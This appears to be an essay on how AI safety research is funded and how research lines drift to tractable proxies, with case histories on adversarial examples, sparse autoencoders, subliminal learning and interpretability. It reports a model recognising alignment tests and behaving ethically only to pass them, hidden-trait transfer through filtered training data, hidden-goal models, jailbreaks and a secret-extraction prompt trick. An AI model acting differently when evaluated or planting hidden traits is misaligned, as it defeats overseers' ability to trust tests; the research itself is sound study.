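The Alignment Project is the milestone-based fund that UK AISI and its partners opened in 2025. ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), another British government funder, runs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop mathematical safety guarantees for AI systems. The table compares the Alignment Project with three of ARIA's calls, for theory, software and cybersecurity. The terms come from UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) and application guidance, and from ARIA's *Safeguarded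 AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* (2024), *Safeguarded AI* (2025) on software, and *Safeguarded AI* (2026) on cybersecurity.

| | Alignment Project | ARIA theory | ARIA software | ARIA cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4–6 months if UK AISI pays, 6–24 months in general | About a year | 27–30 months | 10–15 months |
| Size | £50,000 to £1 million each | Up to £3.5 million for 10–16 awards | £14.2 million for 3–6 teams | £2.5–3.5 million per team |
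| Plan required | Deliverables and timeline | Problem, success criteria and time frame | Draft milestones for every quarter | First target and ideas for later ones |
| Progress checks | Usually monthly | Quarterly reports, peer survey twice a year | Quarterly reports | Every eight weeks |
| Further funding | Possible on request, not guaranteed | New proposal for a second year | Decision after 12 months | Possible extra money for deployment |
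| Changing direction | Needs a signed agreement (UK government grants) | Discuss with programme director | ARIA decides, based on milestones | New target every eight weeks, with ARIA's approval |

ARIA's funding page for *Safeguarded AI* lists only the cybersecurity call as open. UK AISI thought it was unlikely to run a programme like the Alignment Project in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Its smaller Challenge Fund, worth £50,000 to £200,000 per project, also pays monthly in arrears against milestones, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. Open Philanthropy, a private funder, opened its 2025 call by noting that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. A funder who takes that forecast seriously has its own reason to want results soon.

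A long grant can still require results early. ARIA's software teams had up to 30 months of funding but only a year to show that their project was viable. The theory teams had even less time. ARIA expected to sign their contracts by early September 2024 and to decide on second-year funding in March 2025, based on what the first grants had produced. A team that signed in early September would have had about six months to produce something. ARIA also set aside only £1.9 million for the second year and opened it to new applicants, so if it had spent its full first-year budget, it could not have renewed every grant at the same level.

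The two funders also weighed plans differently. Alignment Project proposals had to meet all five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity to deliver. Feasibility meant clear objectives, methods and expected outcomes, so a proposal with a vague plan could fail however important its problem was. ARIA expected theory proposals to be strong on some criteria and weaker on others, which left more room for important problems with uncertain plans. But it still asked for tractable problems, where applicants could explain how work on them would probably lead to progress.

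### One grant from proposal to payment

Suppose a university team wants £120,000 from the Alignment Project to spend six months on the lie-detecting classifier described earlier. The team first writes up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. If UK AISI shortlists the proposal, one of its researchers spends three or four weeks helping the team improve it. A separate panel then makes a recommendation.

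If the money comes from UK AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the team's university signs an agreement based on DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement*. This template divides the grant into six monthly instalments, each with its own deliverables. The university pays the first month's costs itself and claims them back by the tenth working day of the second month. DSIT pays within 30 days of approving the claim. Even with immediate approval, the money might not arrive until the middle of the third month. A project that costs £20,000 a month would have spent about £50,000 by then, which a large university can afford more easily than a small non-profit can. UK AISI considers one advance payment in exceptional cases.

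At the end of the third month, the team realises that its classifier detects the instruction to lie rather than the lie. The finding doesn't threaten its funding, because it has run the experiments it promised. But the team wants to drop the remaining tests and build situations in which models lie unprompted, which is closer to the original question.

Under the template, the recipient may not change the funded activities. If the team switches without permission, DSIT can refuse the fourth month's £20,000 because the team has not delivered the agreed work. The switch also counts as a default, so DSIT could end the grant, and the team would lose the last £40,000. DSIT could also demand back some or all of the £60,000 for the first three months. If DSIT thinks a breach can be put right, it must first give the team a reasonable chance to do so.

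The team can instead ask for a variation, but both sides have to sign it and DSIT can attach conditions. Until they sign, the team must either keep running tests it no longer considers useful or do other work without being sure of getting paid. DSIT can change the activities by giving reasonable written notice. ARIA's terms are similar but less one-sided. Recipients need ARIA's written agreement to change their project, and they may not unreasonably refuse changes that ARIA requests.

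How much these rules restrict a team depends on the wording of the deliverables, which the template leaves blank. "Test the classifier on 5,000 more trivia questions" would tie the team to the proxy, while "Find out whether the classifier detects unprompted lies, and report what failed" would let it change its experiments without asking. UK AISI's staff could also make changes easy, since they typically talk to each team every month and DSIT can revise a project's performance measures after a monthly review. Depending on the research lead, a team might get a new plan approved within weeks or be held to its original list. Figures on how many teams asked to change their project, how long they waited and how often they succeeded would show which is more common.

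### When ARIA changed its own plan

In 2025, ARIA called off a competition that was part of its Safeguarded AI programme. It had planned to give one organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning the programme would need, and had funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. The final deadline was 1 October (ARIA, 2025), and ARIA cancelled the competition around that time.

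David Dalrymple, the programme director at the time, explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, and many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to develop would probably soon arrive without it. He already thought it more likely than not that no team would win. When a colleague suggested stopping immediately, he agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive.

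His successor, Nora Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, that the £18 million went to mathematical and software tools instead. She also gives a second reason for the new direction. The programme had hoped to build international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper" system, but agreement now seemed less likely to come in time. ARIA therefore turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

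Neither reason was a missed milestone. The episode is a good argument for letting funders stop work early, because a fixed multi-year grant might have paid for something that AI companies were about to produce anyway. Time pressure also affected the funder's choice of problem. Dalrymple favoured applications in information technology partly because he expected AI to change society sooner and partly because feedback there comes much faster. Ammann hopes to extend the methods later from cybersecurity to physical systems such as energy networks, but the programme ends in 2027, so other people may have to do much of that work.

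The cybersecurity grants let teams change direction every eight weeks. In each cycle, a team spends six weeks building software and proving mathematically that it has certain security properties. A separate team attacks the software for a week, and in the last week the builders choose their next target with ARIA. Teams therefore don't have to predict in 2026 what will be worth verifying in late 2027, but they do have to choose targets that fit into six weeks or divide them into parts that do.

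Six weeks would once have been far too short to verify much code. ARIA notes that proving the correctness of seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At that rate, four people could verify about 160 lines in six weeks. ARIA is betting that AI can speed up verification enough to make the results useful in practice. If so, the short cycle will exclude far fewer problems than it would have a few years ago, at least in a field where a computer can check each proof.

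### Why funders ask for plans

Public funders have to account for their spending. DSIT requires independent evidence that recipients used a grant for its agreed purpose, and the National Audit Office can inspect the records for seven years afterwards. Private foundations do not have to account to taxpayers, so they are freer to fund loosely defined projects. Accountability explains the need for records better than it explains a ban on changing the project, since a team could document a new experiment as well as the old one.

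Plans also help funders choose among applicants. Carnehl and colleagues point out that applicants often know more about the quality of their ideas than reviewers do. A detailed proposal narrows that gap. Carnehl and colleagues also describe a model by Adda and Ottaviani in which less accurate reviewing attracts weaker applicants. Suppose applying takes time worth £5,000 to a researcher, and the grant is worth £50,000 to them. A researcher with a 5% chance of winning would not apply. If vaguer proposals made reviewers' decisions more random and raised that chance to 15%, applying would be worthwhile. A funder that stopped asking for plans might therefore receive many more weak proposals along with the few unusual ones it hoped to attract.

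Once a project has started, funders can use milestones to detect that it has stalled. ARIA describes its 12-month decision for software teams as a chance to check whether projects have a viable way forward, change course if necessary, and close those that don't. Stopping projects early in this way can make long shots affordable, provided the reviewer can recognise partial progress. Monthly deliverables are a cruder test, because a team can meet every one while its main idea is failing.

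### Research that nobody can specify in advance

The Vitalik Buterin fellowship, which supports PhD students working on existential risks from AI, asked applicants for a technical specification of their research. In a forum debate about what kinds of researchers AI safety needs, one critic argued that the field needs ideas nobody can yet specify, so this requirement excludes the work funders should be trying to support. The critic accepted that a short annual progress report was reasonable, but wanted funders to state explicitly that they were paying for new approaches to the core problems of alignment and would not judge success by academic approval.

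A grantmaker replied that more money would not solve the problem. They doubted that giving promising young researchers one to three years of income, no questions asked, would work well if the recipients lacked mentors, useful feedback or access to advanced models. This is a reason to offer support along with the money, but it does not show that applicants should have to specify their results in advance.

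Economists also recognise the critic's problem. Carnehl and colleagues write that it is often impossible to describe the outcome or value of open-ended research in advance, and they give this as a reason for using grants. The founders of the Wolfskehl Prize could offer money for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1908 because people knew roughly what success would look like. A prize for understanding deception in AI would be much harder to define, so it makes more sense to pay researchers upfront and let them investigate. Funders who pay monthly in arrears for agreed deliverables lose much of this advantage of grants.

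The objection is strongest against calls that require a method and a schedule of results. A researcher with no established approach can still say what the problem is and what would count as progress. ARIA's theory call asked for little more than that. Applicants named a problem and a test of success, such as proving three properties of a mathematical construction, and estimated how long the work would take if the answer was positive. ARIA warned that the original question might be the wrong one and asked teams to discuss any change with the programme director.

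Even these terms would have excluded some people. In Wentworth's story, Alice understands a hard problem well enough to know that she has no way to make progress on it. She could not honestly tell ARIA that her time would probably lead to progress. She might propose a proxy or not apply, and either way the funder would never learn what she had wanted to study. After making their decisions, funders could ask applicants what they would have proposed if they had not needed to promise results. If most named a different project, as the Fast Grants survey of scientists suggests they might, that would support the critics, especially if those projects were harder and not just more expensive.

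## Case histories of research lines that settled on a tractable version

Case histories can help explain why a whole line of research settled on one version of a problem, because the people involved often explained their choices or looked back on them later. Rules, budgets and publication counts show what pressures researchers face, but rarely why they made those choices. The useful facts about each case are what the original problem was, what researchers worked on instead, whether anyone involved blamed deadlines or the need to publish, and what else could explain the choice.

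### Small changes to images

About ten years before the current interest in chatbots, Christian Szegedy and co-authors showed that a neural network could recognise an image correctly and then misclassify a copy with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. This raised the question of how to build AI systems that keep working when somebody tries to fool them. The problem matters for AI safety because filters and monitors have to withstand users, and perhaps other AI systems, that try to get past them.

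Most of the research that followed addressed a narrower problem. The attacker receives an ordinary image, which is a list of pixel values, and may add a change δ to it. The size of the change must stay within a fixed limit ε:

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The letter p specifies the norm, which is the way of measuring the size of a change. If p is infinity, the size is the largest change to any single pixel. If p is 2, it is the straight-line distance between the two images' lists of pixel values, and if p is 0, it is the number of pixels changed. One typical limit lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

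The limit on how much an attack could change an image made scoring easy. Such a small change should not turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog, so the original label still applies and nobody has to inspect the altered image. Suppose a classifier gets 9,500 of 10,000 test images right, and an attack then makes it misclassify 4,500 of those. The classifier's accuracy under attack is 50%, and any other team can try to beat that number with the same images and the same limit.

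Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defences used essentially these rules, often with security as the stated reason. They could not find a real system where attackers would need to make undetectable changes. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it can change a pixel on the edge between black and white by 255, about 32 times the limit of 8.

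An attacker can even submit ordinary, unaltered images until the classifier makes a mistake. If it misclassifies 5% of them, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of at least one error. Many of the defences made classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. A defence that raised the error rate to 10% would increase the attacker's chance to 88%.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-authored the critique, had helped set up the original problem. He and his colleagues meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. But the best solutions mostly trained networks directly on the score and did not seem to work outside the rules. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for images of handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its limit. Its accuracy fell to zero when they changed only the background and left each digit readable.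 Drawing lines across the image at random angles typically fooled it within about six attempts, and required no knowledge of how the network worked.

Even within the rules, the scores were unreliable. Accuracy under attack depends on how well the attack searches for damaging changes, so a weak search makes a defence look stronger than it is. If a better search fooled the classifier in the earlier example on another 3,000 images, its accuracy would fall from 50% to 20%. By 2018, three papers had together shown that 18 published defences were weaker than reported. This problem was likely to recur because no known method can efficiently find the most damaging change for every network.

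In a position paper first posted in February 2025 and since published by ICML as *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues wrote that robustness to small, norm-bounded changes was still largely unsolved after a decade. Meanwhile, the field had moved on to language models, where an attacker can type anything and people disagree about which outputs count as harmful. Researchers had already adopted new proxies for these models, such as whether an attack can make a model begin its reply by agreeing to help.

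Rando and colleagues still recommend formal, well-defined sub-problems for scientific work, arguing that researchers who can't solve those have little hope of solving the broader ones. They also set out an opposing view, that the field looks stuck because it has finally begun to study real threats. Both positions are compatible with the 2018 critique. A narrow problem can be worth studying as science even if solving it would not secure any system, as long as papers do not claim that it would.

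Neither critique blames deadlines or careers, though Gilmer and colleagues do remark that the number of papers shows how much quantifiable rules help follow-up research. This fits what critics of conference deadlines argue, since a student with four months has an obvious reason to choose a problem that comes with images, rules and a score to beat. But without the limit on how much an image may be altered, somebody would have to judge whether each altered image still shows a cat, however much time the researchers had.

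Scientific curiosity is another explanation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives defence against attackers as one reason to study robustness. It also cites the enormous gap between people and machines, which makes robustness a measure of progress separate from ordinary accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues exempt some older research on spam, malware and network intrusion from their criticism because it started from what real attackers do. Those researchers presumably faced publication deadlines too, so contact with real attackers may have kept them on the original problem more effectively than longer deadlines would have.

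### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers want to know what a model is computing, for example whether it is deceiving its user. A model's internal activity at any one point is a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to split this activity into features, each with a meaning that a person can recognise. It describes the list x using a few entries from a much longer dictionary of features, then uses them to rebuild an approximation, x̂. In a common version, training minimises

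‖x − x̂‖² + λS

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list. S is the total strength of the active features, and λ sets how heavily to penalise it. This penalty pushes the SAE to use few features at a time. Ideally, a sentence about a loan from a French bank would activate features for French things, banking and debt, and little else.

This method suited short projects. Researchers don't know what a model's true features are, or whether it has any, but they can measure an SAE's reconstruction error and count its active features. A newcomer could change an SAE's design, train it on a public model and probably see within weeks whether the error had fallen for the same number of active features. Ready-made SAEs and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing their features, reduced the work further.

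Researchers came to work on improving these measurements instead of finding out whether SAEs helped anyone understand a model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda says this happened to his own team at Google DeepMind, which spent most of 2024 on SAEs. In the first half of that year, the team tried to improve its score on a mediocre measure of how well SAEs could reconstruct a model's activity. Nanda doubts that he learned much in those months.

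The team then tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that were not in the detector's training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results on the Alignment Forum in March 2025. They compared SAEs with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of all the numbers in the model's activity. They had expected a classifier using a few meaningful SAE features to be less easily misled by coincidences in the training data, but the SAEs did worse than the linear probes. Because of this and similar findings elsewhere, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

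Smith and colleagues also had one success with SAEs, whose features quickly exposed misleading patterns in the dataset. They removed these patterns before the comparison, which may have put the SAEs at a slight disadvantage, because the linear probes might otherwise have relied on them. The team thought simpler methods could probably have found the same patterns with more time.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result across 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, an ICML paper from a project by two fellows in Nanda's group at MATS. For each dataset, they picked the best of several ordinary classifiers, then checked whether adding SAEs to the options improved the result. They found no advantage, even with difficult training data, where they had expected SAEs to help most.

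Their blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes how promising results kept disappearing. The SAE classifiers' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6% when they could use a whole passage instead of only its last token (a word or part of a word), but fell to 8.7% once an ordinary classifier could do the same. The fellows also found that newer SAE designs reconstructed activity better without doing significantly better on these tasks, so reconstruction, the measure people had been improving, was a poor guide to usefulness.

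In comments on the Google DeepMind post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that such tests don't show whether SAEs find real features, because even a perfect SAE might not produce much better classifiers. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers that depend on only a few concepts work better in new settings, which isn't specific to SAEs. On this view, the team had replaced one proxy with another. It had chosen the task partly because the results would be objectively measurable, which had also made reconstruction error attractive. But unlike a falling reconstruction error, the new task could show that SAEs were failing at something people wanted to do.

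Later experience partly supports both sides. By December 2025, Nanda considered SAEs very good for suggesting unexpected explanations of a model's behaviour, but worse than simple methods for detecting or changing a concept that researchers already had in mind. The March results were about known concepts, so they were sound evidence against using SAEs for such concepts but weak evidence against using them to find unexpected explanations.

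None of these researchers blames a deadline. Nanda attributes the lost months to the lack of a test showing whether the technique was useful, and his team now chooses such tests early. Hope that SAEs might transform the rest of interpretability also contributed, and Smith and colleagues thought the field's heavy investment had been most justified while that still seemed possible.

Nanda's team worked at a large company and probably had fewer fixed deadlines than fellows or students. They may still have felt pressure to publish, but their funding wasn't going to end after ten weeks. Their case suggests that researchers can spend months improving a convenient metric even when they have no short career clock. The MATS project shows that people on a short programme can help correct this. Time mattered there too, because the fellows had posted more favourable results a few months before the final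 paper. If they had stopped then, the record would have contained a modest success for SAEs.

### Subliminal learning

AI developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher has a dangerous trait, developers can try to filter out any output that shows it. The researchers originally asked whether a student could inherit the trait anyway. Anthropic lists the research among the projects from its four-month fellowship.

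The fellows and their co-authors studied a simple version of the question, using these steps:

1. Give a model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. This is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. Train a copy of the original model, without the instruction, on the remaining numbers. This is the student.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

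Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes an effect that researchers called subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up traits from a teacher model's output. In experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, students trained on numbers written by a teacher with a favourite animal or tree named that favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers. It occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

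As well as a teacher with a harmless preference for owls, the researchers used one that gave malicious answers. Its students became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected the filtering had missed some meaningful references to the traits. Alex Cloud, one of the researchers, replied that even the model that produced the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which were linked to a trait.

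Researchers have since worked out much of the mechanism. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a consistent direction. Training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When they undid that shift in the student, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. Different models represent concepts differently, which would explain why the trait seldom passes from one to another.

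Other follow-ups question how often the effect would occur in practice. Many experimenters save computing by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to a model and leaves its original weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. For a square table of weights with 4,000 rows, ordinary training adjusts 16 million numbers, whereas a LoRA add-on of rank 8 adjusts 64,000. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights.

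The effect also depended on the wording around the question. In one experiment, an open model named wolves 8.9% of the time before training and up to 50.4% afterwards, provided the test began with the same standard instructions as the training data. With no instructions, the figure never rose above 13.1%.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the effect was typically absent when they trained all the weights. Restricting how far the model could change made the transfer stronger, though one might expect the opposite. But in *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) got traits to transfer without LoRA by altering the teacher's internal activity directly. OpenAI does not say how its service trains customers' models, so we cannot tell which method the GPT-4.1 results depended on.

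A developer who trains all of a model's weights therefore probably has less to fear from accidental transfer than the first reports suggested. Deliberate attacks are a separate concern and may not need a teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on lists of truly random numbers and changed the models' favourite animals just by choosing which numbers to leave out. They did the work in SPAR, another short programme, and call it preliminary.

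### Why the small experiment was enough

Subliminal learning used a proxy at least as artificial as the image problem, but it had the advantage of testing a claim that a single clear counterexample could refute. Developers might assume that training data is safe once nobody can find anything harmful in it. Versions of the experiment with open models are cheap to run because they need only about 10,000 lists of numbers. The result gave every developer who relies on filtering a reason to check for hidden transfer, even before anyone knew how common it was.

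A defence has to work against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so success against one narrow set of attacks is weak evidence that it will stop the rest. A similar difficulty applies to an SAE that is supposed to reveal everything important in a model. Short projects may therefore be much better at exposing a false assumption than at establishing a general guarantee. In the other two cases, the most informative short projects were often those that broke a defence or found a simple classifier that beat an SAE.

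This suggests that a fellow choosing a problem for a ten-week term can look for a belief that people rely on and that one surprising result would overturn. The risk is that the result doesn't appear. If the student models had shown no preference for owls, the fellows would have learned only that one attempt had failed. Many hard problems also require building or proving something, which a series of counterexamples will not do.

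The fellowship's length may have influenced the choice of a trait that was quick to measure, but nobody involved seems to have said so. Favourite animals would have been a sensible place to start however long the fellowship was, and the team went on to test harmful behaviour. The work also took longer than the four-month fellowship, since the paper appeared in *Nature* only in April 2026 and other teams were still explaining the effect in November. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) describes the effect as both a scientific puzzle and a practical concern.

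### What three chosen cases can show about cause

All three lines of research took place under the conference cycle, so its presence alone cannot explain why they turned out differently. Three cases are also too few to show how often a proxy replaces the problem it was meant to represent. These three are well known because many people worked on them or the results were striking, so they may not be typical.

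The experience of Nanda's team shows that researchers can drift toward a convenient measure without a short fellowship or grant. Subliminal learning shows that a short term does not always stop them from asking an important question. Weaker versions of the critics' claim could still be true, because deadlines may make drift more common or keep researchers on a proxy after its weaknesses are known. The image problem best fits the second possibility, since researchers kept publishing defences for years after the 2018 critique, but the hope of eventually solving it would have had the same effect.

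Nobody blamed deadlines, but this is only modest evidence that deadlines did not matter, because researchers rarely write in a paper that they chose a problem because they could finish it before a deadline. A frank retrospective is more informative, and in his, Nanda blames the lack of a good test. But he was leading an established team, and a student who wrote one of the fifty defence papers might remember different reasons.

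Interviews with those students could help, particularly if they still had their early proposals. If most had planned to secure a real system and switched to norm-bounded changes as a submission date approached, that would be direct evidence that incentives shaped their choice of problem. If they had started with the standard problem because everyone around them studied it, longer deadlines would probably have led to more papers on the same problem.

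## The argument that deadlines and deliverables discipline vague research

Defenders of deadlines can also cite the sparse autoencoder story, since Nanda's team at Google DeepMind learned much more once it had a test of whether its technique was useful. Defenders argue that a researcher who must deliver a concrete result by a fixed date has to find such a test early.

A researcher can spend a year thinking about whether overseers could tell when an AI is deceiving them and still not settle what counts as deception. A researcher who has promised a working lie detector by June must pick a model, decide which statements count as lies and say how many false alarms are acceptable. These choices may be bad, but other people can see them and object. If the detector fails on the first realistic lies, the researcher finds out in spring instead of three years later, and the funder can move the money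 elsewhere.

The argument is especially strong in AI safety because the systems that worry researchers most do not exist yet. Unlike an engineer with a bad theory of bridges, who eventually sees a bridge fall, a researcher with a bad theory of superhuman AI may get no feedback except other people's opinions until it is too late. Researchers therefore have to create their own tests that could prove them wrong.

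### The pragmatic turn in interpretability

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, is the fullest recent version of this argument. It defends concrete tasks and time limits that researchers set for themselves, and does not rely on conference dates or grant milestones.

The team had previously aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but gave this up partly because progress had been disappointing. Sparse autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of disappearing, and networks often compensated when researchers disabled a component, which made experiments hard to interpret. Meanwhile, models had begun to do things that researchers could previously only theorise about, such as detecting when they were being tested. The team also thinks human-level AI within two to five years is likely enough to favour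 work that could be useful by then. But it says it would want quick feedback even if such AI were 20 years away.

The researchers start each project with an account of how the work could help advanced AI go well. They use it to pick a "North Star", a meaningful intermediate goal, and then a "proxy task" that they can attempt on today's models. They ask whether succeeding at the task would make them believe they had moved closer to the North Star, and if not, they look for another task. This question is close to the test suggested earlier for telling a stepping stone from a substitution.

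Google DeepMind's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model misbehaved 0% of the time. It had become much better at recognising tests, and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wanted to see how it would behave if it did not think it was being tested. As Nanda describes the method, the researchers compared the model's internal activity on a prompt about being in a test with its activity on a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference from the model's activity while running the tests again. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

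The 8% figure could be misleading if the subtracted activity also represented something related to bad behaviour, because subtracting it might have caused the misconduct. Nanda's team doubts this happened but says researchers need to check for it. Either way, the model's ability to recognise tests was enough reason to distrust the 0% figure.

Google DeepMind recommends a time limit for projects that begin with curiosity instead of a task. Its own target is two weeks, with a pause every few days to ask what the big idea is. At the end, the researchers look for a task that could confirm their insight, even one as simple as predicting what a change to the model will do. If they find none, they may set one further fixed period and should then stop, though they can still try a different approach to the same problem. The team accepts that some research, such as developing new model designs, needs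 longer.

A short time limit on each idea can help a lot when there are many ideas to try. Suppose one group drops any idea that shows no promise within two weeks, while another gives every idea six months. The first group can try 26 ideas a year and the second can try two. Even if six months is always enough to recognize a good idea, the first group will find more of them as long as more than one good idea in thirteen shows promise within two weeks. But if a problem has only three known approaches, and all of them take longer than two weeks to show promise, the first group will reject all three within six weeks.

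The audit itself came partly from looser exploration. According to Google DeepMind, it began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not especially helpful along the way. Fellows in a MATS project he mentored spent a month or two without a clear goal on the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. They eventually found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to that character, and could then test whether strengthening it made the model harder to manipulate. Nanda's team concedes that starting with a proxy task might have led nowhere. It attributes Lindsey's success partly to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

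### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

A team can keep improving on its proxy task after those improvements have stopped reflecting progress toward the larger goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test made of such cases and miss every strategic lie. The DeepMind team's answer is to check regularly for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal, try it on different data, and replace it if necessary.

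One reviewer objected that the strategy does not specify who should do the checking, how, or when. The people who built the task have the most invested in it, and a two-week limit gives them little time to question it. A rival team or an outside auditor would probably do better, but the strategy does not require either.

The hidden-goal test shows both the value of a concrete task and the risk that it measures the wrong thing. Researchers trained a model to pursue a secret goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to find it. Google DeepMind cites this as proof that a task can measure understanding and not just performance. But the investigators also had a dataset containing some of the documents used to plant the goal, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Nanda's team acknowledges this flaw in a footnote but still values the work.

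A proxy can also go out of date. One easy way to extract a secret is to force a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is". A commenter on the strategy expects smarter models to recognise this trick, and suggests testing methods on models that researchers have trained to spot it. The person who replied accepted artificial models for narrow questions like this one, but preferred real behaviour wherever it offers a good proxy. The method that works best on current models may therefore be the wrong one to rely on later, even if the researchers ran every comparison correctly.

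Another critic worries that a focus on task performance will displace efforts to understand models. Examining a model's internals takes more effort than asking it questions. If both are judged by the same score, research that teaches people something about the model without raising the score may lose support. Nanda's team accepts part of this tradeoff, since it advises trying the simplest methods first and wants ambitious work judged by its practical results too.

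### Research without a planned use

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a broader objection in the comments on Google DeepMind's post. He thinks that reasoning about impact and about what will pay off within ten years steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest improvements, and that many people expect such work to reduce the risk from AI substantially. Ngo doubts that this kind of work reliably helps at all.

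In the post, the team concedes that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. They argue that the field probably has too much already, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work. This is their impression and isn't based on a count, and they admit they find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

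*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answered the pragmatic strategy with the story of Galileo. In 1609 Galileo improved the new Dutch spyglass from three-fold to twenty-fold magnification and showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away. The senators saw its military value and doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that this was not idle curiosity, because Galileo had long been thinking about whether the Earth moved. Bau agreed and revised the passage.

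Galileo had no application in mind, but he had a question and an instrument that could quickly show him something he did not expect. His case counts against requiring researchers to name a use for their work in advance, but not against requiring a test of it.

Darwin and Einstein are harder cases for the defenders, because both went years without publishable results on their main questions. Both could still get criticism from other people, though. A commenter on Wentworth's essay noted that Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters and Einstein more than 14,500, but didn't know how many were about science. Like the prize winners discussed earlier, all these examples also leave out the people who followed their curiosity for a decade, found nothing and were forgotten.

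Gao (2025) argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that even the goal of fully understanding neural networks allows frequent testing. Researchers can look for a circuit, the set of parts that produces a behaviour, and check whether the behaviour survives when they disable everything else. A well-known circuit from 2022 for one simple behaviour contained more than two dozen components with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is inexact because the team trained new models to be easy to interpret instead of explaining existing ones.

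One commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable because no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. That may be right, but the circuits can still get simpler and the tests stricter. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both posts, credits the pragmatic side with grounding research in actual behaviour but finds something missing in each approach.

### Tractability or streetlighting

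The reviewer who defended much streetlighting as sensible prioritisation argued that hard problems, as people usually state them, are not yet research questions. For example, "Nobody knows what is going on inside these networks" is an observation, while "Edit a model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data" is a problem somebody can solve or fail to solve. On this view, researchers make progress on the first by finding problems like the second whose solutions would also be useful in a larger plan.

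The reviewer adds that theorists publish different lists of the hard problems, so most of the lists must be partly wrong. People who refuse to adjust can spend years on an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach, and the reviewer guesses that this has done as much harm as streetlighting. But the reviewer also blames publication incentives for distorting research, and wants funders to pay more to people whose results are hard for outsiders to recognise. One can therefore favour choosing tractable problems without defending conference deadlines.

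Another reply was that critics of today's safety research could be making the same mistake as the many academics who for years looked down on simply making language models larger. At the time, nobody could tell whether an early system that wrote stories about unicorns was a step toward general intelligence or an amusement.

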